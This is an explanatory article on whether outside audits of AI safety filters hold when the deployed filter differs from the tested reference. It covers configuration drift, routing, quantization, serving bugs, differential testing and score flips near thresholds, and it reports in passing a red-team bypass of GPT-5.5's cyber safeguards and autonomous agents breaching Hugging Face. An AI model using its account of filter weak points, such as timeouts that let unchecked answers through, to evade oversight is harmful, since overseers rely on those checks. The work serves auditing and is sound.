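# Audit validity when the deployed safety filter differs from the audited version

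## What does an audit of a safety filter examine?

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually run a safety filter alongside the model. The filter scores requests or answers for harmful content and blocks, flags or escalates those that score above a threshold. In an audit, outsiders, often from a government institute or a specialist firm, test how well the filter works. They usually test a reference version, which the company specifies, documents and gives to them, rather than the production version that handles real traffic. If the two differ, even a sound test of the reference version may be weak evidence of how well the production version works.

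In a case from April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, examined the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the institute found a general way past them after six hours of expert work. The method worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration issue. OpenAI does not explain what the issue was.

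OpenAI also reports in the card that its final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber bypass from separate red-teaming campaigns, in which other outside experts tried to defeat the safeguards to find their weaknesses. It reports the same for biological misuse. This evidence is useful but narrow, because it covers only known bypasses and does not establish whether the final configuration stopped the one that the institute had found.

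### The parts of a filter

GPT-5.5's cyber filter has two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the content of a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, the system passes the content to a slower reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI published for applying written safety policies. The reasoning model classifies each answer using a taxonomy of cyber threats, and the system blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

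Every filter of this kind has an input, a score, a threshold and an action. The topic classifier's input is the text of requests and answers, and its score is typically a number for how likely the text is to concern cybersecurity. When the score reaches the threshold, the system escalates. The reasoning model gives a category instead of a number. Its threshold separates the categories that are blocked from those that are allowed, and the action is a block.

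Some filters check more than text. With GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check confirms the harm or clears the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that activation patterns differ between models, so the company trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one. An auditor therefore cannot test such a filter apart from its model and expect the result to hold.

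An auditor who wants to record exactly which filter they tested has to record its configuration, which means everything that fixes its behaviour:

- the weights of each classifier, which are the numbers it learned in training;
- the code that runs the classifiers and combines their results;
- the thresholds;
- the policy text that a reasoning model applies;
- the preprocessing, such as how the software cuts up or cleans a text before scoring it;
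- the numerical precision of the calculation;
- the routing, which determines which users, products and requests go through which filter.

Auditors can easily overlook routing, which determines the configuration that handles each request. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security researchers a more permissive setting than the general public gets, so two people can send the same request on the same day and be subject to different configurations.

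*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside audits of leading AI companies examine the whole served system as a user meets it, meaning the model together with its prompts, filters, routing and serving software. Even if the model stays the same, a looser threshold or a different safety classifier can materially change the risk. The paper defines "configuration drift" as the error of treating a tested configuration as a stand-in for the deployed one without establishing that they match. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a less exhaustive record, in which companies log the guardrails and other settings that materially shape behaviour, but not every low-level setting. Somebody then has to decide which settings are material, and this can be hard to do without testing. Numerical precision, for example, looks like a low-level setting, but only a test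 can show whether it changes what a given filter blocks.

### Misses and false alarms

Auditors mostly express a filter's quality in two numbers. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Suppose an auditor sends a filter 10,000 items, of which 200 are harmful. The counts here are invented:

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
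|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful items | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless items | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

The filter misses 20 of the 200 harmful items, a miss rate of 10%, and blocks 98 of the 9,800 harmless items, a false alarm rate of 1%. Because harmless items are so much more common, those 98 false alarms still make up over a third of everything the filter blocks. Neither rate means much alone, because lowering the blocking threshold generally reduces misses and increases false alarms, and a filter that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero.

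Companies often publish a filter's recall, which is the share of harmful items it catches. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitoring system has a recall of 80.6% in cybersecurity and 94.8% in biology, so it missed 19.4% and 5.2% of the harmful items in the tests. These figures come from a deliberately difficult set of borderline cases, past investigations and synthetic examples. They do not estimate how often harmful content gets through in ordinary use, and a different test set would give different rates for the same filter.

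With two stages in a row, the audit result also depends on which part the auditor tests. If the topic classifier fails to escalate 5% of harmful items, and the reasoning model lets through 10% of the harmful items that reach it, the whole filter blocks 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of harmful items and misses 14.5%. An auditor who received only the reasoning model would measure a miss rate of 10%, which is correct for that component but understates the miss rate of the whole filter. Using two stages lowers the false alarm rate, because both have to flag a harmless item before the system blocks it. If the classifier escalates 20% of harmless items and the reasoning model blocks 2% of those, the overall false alarm rate is 0.4%. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 cover the two stages together, so they describe the whole filter.

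The opposite problem arises when a test covers more than the filter. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a safeguarded configuration of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models. But SecureBio's test also counts answers in which the model itself avoids the question. The rates therefore describe the served system, and they don't show how much of the change came from the filter and how much from the model's own training.

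### What access an auditor can have

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor queries an endpoint, an address where their software sends requests and receives answers. An auditor who uses the public product is certainly testing a production version, though possibly not the one that serves other accounts. They see only the outcome, so when a request fails, they may not know whether the filter blocked it or the model declined.

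Companies can solve this with a special endpoint for testers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out several options for filters. The company can let evaluators switch the filters off, so they can run the same requests with and without the filters and measure the difference. It can show them how each classifier responded to a request. At the deepest level of access, it can let them inspect and test the classifiers separately from the model. However, the auditor tests whatever the company has loaded behind the endpoint, and has to trust that it is the right version.

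A company can also give the auditor a copy of the filter. The auditor can then run as many tests as their computers allow and repeat them exactly, without the company seeing the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends test environments that the audited company can neither observe nor influence, so that it cannot prepare its system for the test. Companies have reason to hesitate, however, because what an evaluator learns about a classifier's weaknesses would help attackers if it leaked, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out.

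An auditor who can inspect a filter's code and weights can find problems that their test items missed. For example, they can see that the code exempts a certain group of customers, which queries from an ordinary account would never reveal. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes this "white-box" access from "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, deployment details and the company's internal findings. Deployment details may well be more useful than the weights for checking whether the tested filter is the one in use.

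Finally, auditors can work on site. This lowers the risk of leaks, so a company may be willing to show them more, but the company still sets the terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. This was an incident investigation, but a filter audit could face the same limits.

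Deeper access does not always give a better audit. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits using small neural networks as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and depth of access to the model under test. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Depth of access was decisive in detecting that a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. None of the models in the study was a safety filter, so applying these results to filters involves some guesswork. A miss rate, much like a fairness gap, is an average over many items, so a large number of queries may be enough to estimate it. Checking that the answers come from the right system looks more like the substitution task, so deeper access may matter more there.

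### Two claims in one finding

An audit finding is useful to users only if a configuration of the filter had the property in question, such as a miss rate below 5% on a stated test set, and users encounter that configuration. Tests of a reference version can support the first claim but not the second, however many items the auditor sends, because the second depends on what the company installed and where.

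In the GPT-5.5 case, the institute found a general way past an earlier configuration but could not check the final one. OpenAI is the only source for the claims that the launch configuration blocked the known bypasses from the other campaigns and that users got this configuration.

Much of what companies publish concerns only the property. OpenAI states that the results in its system cards describe offline evaluations except where it notes otherwise. In an offline evaluation, the company runs a model or filter on prepared test items, away from live traffic. This approach is useful because the tests are repeatable and put no real user at risk. Some published results do not describe the default product. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the scores for developing software exploits are labelled as reflecting a special access programme for defenders, not the default production configuration.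 *Path to Astra* also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of runs in another test, and notes that OpenAI ran this test without cyber safeguards. These labels help because readers would otherwise assume the numbers describe the product.

Companies can also be wrong about what they tested. In September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The error didn't involve safety filters, but a misconfigured filter test would undermine the claim about the property in the same way.

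Outsiders have little evidence for judging the claim about users. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that no public mechanism verifies that the weights, system prompt and classifier configuration in service match the evaluated ones. The auditor can ask for evidence, but that costs money. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors work through an endpoint for a few weeks to a few months and largely accept the company's statements without checking them, at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. From the next level up, at $1 million or more, they also verify that the systems they examine are the ones the company deploys.

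An auditor needs, among other things, to identify the tested filter in a way that lets others recognise it later. A safety claim that meets this condition is a bound claim. Software engineers' standard tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. In practice, any change to the file, even to a single bit, produces a different string. If the audit report contains the hash of the tested file, anyone who later holds a file can check whether it is the same one. But a hash of the weights stays the same when an engineer edits a threshold in a separate settings file, so the auditor needs hashes for every part of the configuration. A hash also changes when an engineer edits only a comment in the code, even though the code behaves identically.

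A hash alone can't show that a program was built from the source code an auditor read, because build tools often write incidental details such as the date into the program, so the same code can produce a different file each time. A reproducible build always produces the same file, bit for bit, from the same source code. An auditor can then build the filter from the code they inspected and compare its hash with that of the company's file. This works for a filter's code but rarely for its weights, because companies can seldom repeat a training run exactly. For weights, the auditor has to rely on the hash of the file they tested. Even a perfect match doesn't show that a server is running that file. To check that, the auditor needs further evidence, such as attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it has loaded.

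OpenAI's later system cards describe outside testing in more detail than the GPT-5.5 card did, but they do not establish whether the testers saw the final safeguards. For GPT-5.6, four private red-teaming organisations had access for over a month from 3 June 2026, through an endpoint that, according to OpenAI, "mirrors product behavior". Such an endpoint can still run a different configuration from the product. OpenAI was also improving the safeguards in response to the findings throughout that time, so the version available to testers in early June was not the one it launched in July. The UK AI Security Institute could see the exact wording of the policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels while it tested, and it found general bypasses in every round. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific bypasses that the institute had reported, but the institute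 expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI does not say that the institute tested the launch configuration.

For GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations again tested the safeguards, this time through a testing API that let them see blocking decisions at different stages. They found no bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria. That is a better result than for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI does not say whether the API ran the final safeguards, and it mentions no test by the UK institute in its account of the safeguard testing. OpenAI says SecureBio's figures come from "a safeguard configuration" but does not indicate whether it deployed that configuration.

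## Why does production code differ from the reference version?

Researchers usually develop a safety filter in code that is easy to read and change. The engineers who deploy it need code that runs fast and cheaply on the company's own hardware, so they convert or rewrite it. That work can introduce differences between the two versions, and so can any adjustment after launch. Engineers intend most of these differences, and many have no effect on what the filter blocks, but an auditor who has seen only the reference version can't tell which ones change what it blocks.

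### What a reference implementation is for

*Reference Implementation*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a reference implementation as one that gives the definitive interpretation of a standard's requirements. If the written specification is ambiguous, an engineer can run the program to see what it does. Engineers also use it to confirm that the standard is workable and to validate the tools that test other implementations. NIST notes that it may or may not have the quality of a commercial product.

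An example from machine learning is ONNX, an open format for describing models so that they can run outside the framework in which researchers trained them. The project offers a Python runtime, a program that executes models, to clarify what each operation in the format means and to help with debugging. The developers do not intend it for production or aim to make it fast, and companies run the same models on faster runtimes.

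A reference can contain mistakes too. ONNX's developers warn in the Python runtime's code that mismatches with the official specification may remain. The problem is worse for a safety filter, because there is usually no complete specification. The company has a written policy, but the classifier's weights determine how the filter handles many borderline cases that the policy doesn't mention. If the production version blocks a harmful message that the reference version lets through, it has done a better job, but engineers checking for agreement would still record a mismatch.

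Companies do much of this rewriting to cut costs. Suppose a company handles a billion requests a day and its filter takes 50 milliseconds of a chip's time for each. That is 50 million seconds of chip time a day, or about 580 chips running around the clock. A version that takes half as long would free about 290 of them. A faster filter also helps users, because their answers often have to wait for it.

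Large companies may also use several kinds of chip. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimisations, as the company explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). A filter that ran on all of them would have at least three production versions of its low-level code, and an auditor testing through a single endpoint might encounter only one.

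### From the research checkpoint to live traffic

A filter starts as a checkpoint, a set of weights saved from training, and research code that uses them to compute a score. Engineers often export the model to a format such as ONNX so that each server needs only a runtime, not all the training software. An ONNX file records which version of the format's set of operations it uses, and an operation's definition can change between versions. Addition, for example, changed in versions 6, 7, 13 and 14, so a file marked version 12 uses the definition from version 7, and one marked version 15 uses the definition from version 14. ONNX also has few operations for text, so engineers may have to rebuild the part of the filter that prepares the text, and they can make mistakes doing so.

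The preprocessing code splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, and turns each into a number. If the production code handles accented letters or line breaks differently from the research code, the classifier receives different numbers and may give a different score, even though its weights are identical. The preprocessing code also shortens texts that exceed the classifier's limit. If the research code keeps the last 4,000 tokens and the production code keeps the first 4,000, a test set of shorter messages won't reveal the difference.

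Next, a compiler translates the model into instructions for a particular chip, and may merge or reorder operations to save time. Engineers often also lower the numerical precision, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 or 32. This rounds the weights and shifts the scores slightly, which can change the decision on items close to the threshold. Some GPUs also round intermediate sums for speed, according to PyTorch's developers, whose software is widely used for machine learning. They say this is often harmless for training, but warn of unexpected results such as infinite values.

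Rounding also makes the result depend on how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds this to 101. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces differing answers from the same model and prompt to this effect, which also appears when the number of GPUs changes. A filter can therefore score the same message slightly differently at busy and quiet times, even if nobody has changed the code.

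A reasoning model used as a filter has additional settings because it has to write out its verdict. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the open model Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with limits on output length. When the model reasoned before answering under a 256-token limit, it used all its tokens on reasoning and never reached an answer field. In another test, Verma scored one fixed set of outputs using three rules for finding the answer in the text, and the measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule. These were mathematics tests, but a filter could fail in the same ways if its production settings cut it off before the verdict or if the server looked for the verdict in the wrong place.

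The company also has to decide what happens when the filter gives no verdict in time. The system can withhold the answer, which annoys users when the filter is slow, or let it through. An offline test seldom shows which option the company chose, because the test can wait for the filter to finish. Letting unchecked answers through may have only a small effect. If a filter misses 10% of harmful items, and 0.1% of requests time out and go through unchecked, the miss rate rises to 10.09%. The increase could be much larger for long conversations if these take the longest to check and time out most often.

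Other changes need no new model or compiler. A product team may raise the threshold if live traffic produces more false alarms than the research team expected. Policy staff can edit the text that a reasoning model applies. Engineers can route one product or region to a smaller filter. Vetted customers may get exemptions, as in OpenAI's programme for security researchers. *Silent Updates* observes that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model itself, while many changes after launch happen in the parts around it.

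Finally, companies often introduce a new version in stages, sending it perhaps 1% of traffic, then 10%, then everything. Until they finish, two versions are in production. An audit can lead to another new version, since a company that learns of a weakness will want to fix it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

### Faults and deliberate changes

An auditor can find many deliberate changes, such as a product team raising a threshold, by requesting the records that a well-run company keeps, but finding faults takes tests. If a new tokeniser mishandles accented letters, for example, the filter will treat French differently without anyone having decided that it should, and the records will show at most that engineers updated the tokeniser.

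In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March to shorten long waits, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 16 April it also deliberately added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

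On 26 March, Anthropic made a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model repeatedly lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. An unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested external builds. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build instead of the one for testing new features.

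The problems affected only Claude Code and two related products, not the API, which developers use to access the model directly. An auditor who tested only through the API would not have found them. None of the problems involved a safety filter.

Outputs alone may not reveal which part of a system has changed. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a proof that a model with a hidden adjustment to its word probabilities can produce exactly the same outputs as a different model without one. Telling them apart requires more information, such as internal records or access to the components.

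The same model can also come with different filters because different companies sell it. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, which in 2025 ran Microsoft's own content filter on requests and answers by default. The filter blocked text that it rated medium or high severity for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. OpenAI's own API did not apply that filter. OpenAI trained its models to refuse some requests and monitored for abuse, but its content scoring was a separate moderation service, and developers decided whether to call it and what to do with the scores. Neither arrangement was a fault, but a miss rate measured through one seller was weak evidence of the miss rate through the other, even when the model had the same name.

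### Serving bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, Claude users reported worse answers, and Anthropic eventually found three overlapping faults in its serving infrastructure. One fault, starting on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this much worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in the worst hour, on 31 August. After a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

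The fault was rare on some other services that sold the same model. At its peak it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock, and on Google's Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004% of requests. An auditor who sent 10,000 requests through Vertex AI would have had at most about a 4% chance of encountering it.

Another fault began on 25 August, when a misconfiguration on the TPU servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

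The remaining fault, which was the hardest to diagnose, was in the code that chooses each token. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random. To avoid very unlikely tokens, Anthropic's software considers only the most probable ones, taking enough to reach a total probability that is typically 0.99 or 0.999. It finds them with an operation called top-k, which returns the k most probable tokens. Sorting the whole list is slow because the model is spread across tens of chips, so Anthropic used an approximate top-k, which saves time by allowing errors among the least probable tokens.

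The trouble started with numerical precision. The model calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPUs work natively with 32 bits, and the compiler could by default convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009 round to the same number in this 16-bit format but remain distinct in 32 bits. Operations at different precisions could therefore give different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes that token dropped out altogether.

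In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround because the software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which it should always choose that token. Engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround in late August 2025 (*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* gives both 25 and 26 August), believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been masking a deeper bug in the approximate top-k operation, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, dropping tokens from the top of the list instead of the bottom.

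The symptoms varied with which operations ran before and after, and even with whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests too. It restored the earlier code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the problem there.

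Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k and ran more operations in 32-bit precision. These changes slightly reduced efficiency and slightly altered the model's behaviour. Anthropic told developers that results might differ near the probability cut-off and that they might want to adjust their settings. Fixing a fault in a filter could likewise mean that an earlier audit no longer describes it exactly.

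Repairs also took time to reach every server. On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gave 4 September as the end of the routing fault, but the rollout of the fix continued until 18 September. An auditor who used the log to determine which version was running on a given day could have been wrong for some platforms.

The top-k fault would not have affected a safety filter that only produces a score, because such a classifier doesn't choose tokens, but it could have affected a reasoning model that writes its verdict. The routing fault could have affected either kind. Ordinary evaluations can also miss such problems. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not pick up the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them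 continuously on its production systems.

InfoQ quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised the "apparent absence of unit tests", small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Hearn pointed out that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only printed the outputs. A test that compared the approximate top-k with an exact one might well have caught the fault earlier. But it would have needed the right batch size and configuration, and a single run could still have missed an intermittent fault.

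### How engineers check one version against another

Engineers can start with a conformance suite, a fixed collection of inputs with expected outputs. ONNX has one for runtimes. Some of its tests check a single operation, such as addition, and others check a whole model. A similar suite for a filter might contain several thousand texts, along with the tokens, raw scores and decisions that the reference version produced for each. Recording all three helps locate faults. If the tokens match but the scores don't, the fault is in the model's calculation rather than the text preparation. The score comparison needs a small tolerance, because harmless rounding would otherwise cause constant failures.

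Such a suite covers only the cases someone put in it. *GLOSSARY of Conformance Terminology*, from the industry standards body OASIS, says that tests of this kind can show that a program does not conform, but passing them doesn't prove that it does.

Engineers can test many more cases if they don't need to know the right answers in advance. In differential testing, they give the same input to two or more comparable programs and investigate any difference in the results. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how a team at the computer company DIGITAL used this method on C compilers. Random characters soon stopped being useful as input because the compilers rejected them at the first stage. The team therefore built generators for increasingly realistic programs, up to ones that compiled, ran and printed their results. It also created more cases by making small random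 changes to these programs. When two compilers gave different results, software kept removing parts of the test program for as long as the difference remained. This typically cut 500 or 600 lines to a few, and often took more than 10,000 compilations.

The team had to separate real faults from legitimate differences. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two correct compilers can give different results. Rounding errors also caused differences, which the team avoided by printing only a few significant digits. A filter team has to be more careful with rounding, because a difference that moves a score across the threshold changes what the user sees.

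McKeeman also treats settings as a kind of input. When the team first varied the compiler's options, the first test revealed that one compiler could not compile its own header files. The equivalent for a filter would be to vary the batch size, length limit and hardware as well as the text. Large companies also compare successive versions of their own software in this way. Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe the practice at Google in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*.

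Artificial inputs may still differ from what users send. In a shadow run, the system copies live requests to a new version of the filter and records its decisions, while users continue to get the old version's decisions. This exposes the new version to real languages, message lengths and traffic peaks. If the reference version is too slow to keep up, engineers can run it later on a sample of the same requests.

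Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a shadow run of a million requests includes only about 100 harmful ones, so a company also needs a prepared set of harmful items. Privacy is another constraint because someone may have to read the messages on which the versions disagree. During the 2025 incident, Anthropic's privacy controls stopped engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

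Engineers can look for differences between training and serving code even without a new version to test. They record the exact tokens that the production server passed to the filter and the score the filter returned, then run the original text through the training code. If the tokens differ, the fault is in how the text is prepared. Some teams also compare the distribution of scores in training data and live traffic. This check is weaker because the distribution can shift when users start asking about different things, even if the code is the same.

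A staged rollout is a last check if the company waits long enough at each stage to notice problems. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised such waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. An auditor working during a rollout needs to record which version handled each test request.

### When both versions are wrong

Agreement between two versions doesn't show that either is right. The best-known evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. The idea dates from 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The method works well only if the programs rarely fail on the same input. Some advocates suggested that testers save effort by running two versions on many cases and accepting the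 output whenever the versions agreed.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been run on several million tests.

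The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in over 99% of cases. If they had failed independently, with failure probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that none failed on a given test would have been

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one failed would have been

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The chance of two or more failing together would then be 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates that the researchers observed, this gives about 126 joint failures in a million tests. They recorded 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed at once. In one pair of programs from different universities, the better program failed on 323 tests, and the other failed on all of those too. By chance alone, that pair would be expected to have less than one joint failure.

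The students had made similar mistakes. Several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and more than one student remembered 0 degrees but forgot 180. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused the mistakes, since they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment.

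The experiment used a single problem and short programs of at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other software, and that N-version programming could still be useful. Some advocates of the technique attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of misrepresenting it. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

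A reference filter and its production version are far less independent than the students' programs, because they normally share weights. When the reference version misses a harmful message, the production version will usually miss it too. Filters also often choose only between blocking and allowing a message, so two versions that are both wrong about a message must agree. The disagreement rate could be zero even if both versions missed half of all harmful messages.

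Comparing a filter with another team's could expose some of these shared misses, but Knight and Leveson's result suggests it would expose fewer than one might hope, especially if both teams trained their filters on similar data. AI has made extra versions much cheaper to write, and The Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with producing many from one specification. If the same AI model writes both the production code and the program that checks it, both may well contain the same misreading of the specification.

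Differential tests and shadow runs can therefore support the claim that an audit result for the reference version also applies in production. They can't produce that result, because someone has to decide, without relying on either version, which messages are harmful.

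## How much can a small difference change what the filter blocks?

Most numerical differences between a reference version and a production version are tiny, and most don't affect users. If the threshold is 0.80, the filter still blocks a message whose score drops from 0.97 to 0.96, but it lets through a message whose score drops from 0.803 to 0.793.

### When a decision flips

Call the reference version's score s, the threshold t and the production version's error d, so that the production score is s + d. If both versions block every score of t or more, they can decide differently only when

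|s − t| ≤ |d|.

The sign of the difference in score determines whether a block can become a pass or a pass can become a block. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) gives the exact rule, which can be applied to filters. If the audited filter gives a message a score of s, the deployed filter gives it s + d, and both block scores of t or higher, then a block becomes a pass when s ≥ t > s + d, and a pass becomes a block when s < t ≤ s + d. The overall effect also depends on how many messages score close to the threshold.

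Suppose an auditor has 10,000 harmful messages and the threshold is 0.80. The reference version blocks 9,000 and misses 1,000. Of the blocked messages, 200 score less than 0.01 above the threshold or exactly on it. Of the missed ones, 300 score no more than 0.01 below it. These counts are invented:

| Error in the production version | Newly missed | Newly blocked | Decisions changed | Miss rate |
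|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Every score 0.01 lower | 200 | 0 | 200 | 12% |
| Every score 0.01 higher | 0 | 300 | 300 | 7% |
| Half 0.01 lower, half 0.01 higher, at random | about 100 | about 150 | about 250 | about 9.5% |

The mixed errors change more decisions than the uniform drop, but they change the miss rate only a quarter as much because many of the changes cancel out. An auditor therefore needs to know how many decisions differ and in which direction. A uniform drop of 0.01 has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.01, so it would also reduce false alarms.

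The number of flips also depends on the test items. A set with many borderline cases, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, would probably show more flips than ordinary traffic, where most messages are plainly harmless.

Many filters are guard models, which are language models trained to classify content. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe how one turns its answer into a score. The model gives a raw number z to each of the words "safe" and "unsafe", and the software calculates

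p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)).

The filter blocks a message if its score p, which depends only on the gap between the two raw numbers, reaches the threshold. An error of 0.1 in that gap moves a score of 0.50 to about 0.525, but a score of 0.99 only to about 0.991. With a threshold near the middle, small errors therefore don't change confident decisions.

OpenGuardrails also lets customers choose the threshold for each request, with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as standard settings. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lets through everything that scores between the two. This has the same effect as lowering every score by 0.2, which is a larger change than rounding usually causes.

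A filter that reasons before giving a verdict chooses one token after another, each with its own gap between the two leading candidates, and each choice can flip. Du and colleagues, cited by Zhang and Chu, found that whether the next token changed depended mainly on how that gap compared with the numerical error. A long chain of reasoning gives a small error many chances to change a token, and one early change can alter all the reasoning after it.

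The error can be large. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes two conversions of a phishing classifier to INT8, a format that stores numbers as 8-bit integers. One made the classifier four times smaller and 1.83 times faster. It gave identical results on confident cases but moved borderline scores by up to 77 points. The other, a "static" conversion, eliminated all the confident phishing detections.

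An auditor therefore can't tell from a format's name how large the errors are. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) compared two chip vendors' conversion tools on an object-detection model, using nominally the same INT8 recipe. Accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.27 with one tool and stayed at 0.44 with the other, even though the second tool converted more of the model. The paper attributes the difference to how each tool chose the range of values the 8-bit numbers had to cover.

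The direction of the change is also hard to predict. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that compression raised a model's confidence on some tasks and lowered it on others. Compression also narrowed the gap in confidence between the model's correct and incorrect answers. In a filter, a narrower gap could move more messages' scores towards the blocking threshold, where another small change would alter whether they are blocked.

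### Why high agreement proves little

Two versions of the filter that agree on 99.95% of requests in the same traffic may still disagree on a large share of the harmful ones. Harmful requests can be so rare that the remaining 0.05% is enough to contain that share.

Suppose that a share P of N requests is harmful and that the versions disagree on a share D of all requests. Let a be the number of harmful requests that only the production version misses, and b the number that only the reference version misses. The production version's miss rate is then higher by (a − b)/(PN), or lower if b is larger. Since a and b together can't exceed the DN disagreements,

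difference in miss rates ≤ D/P.
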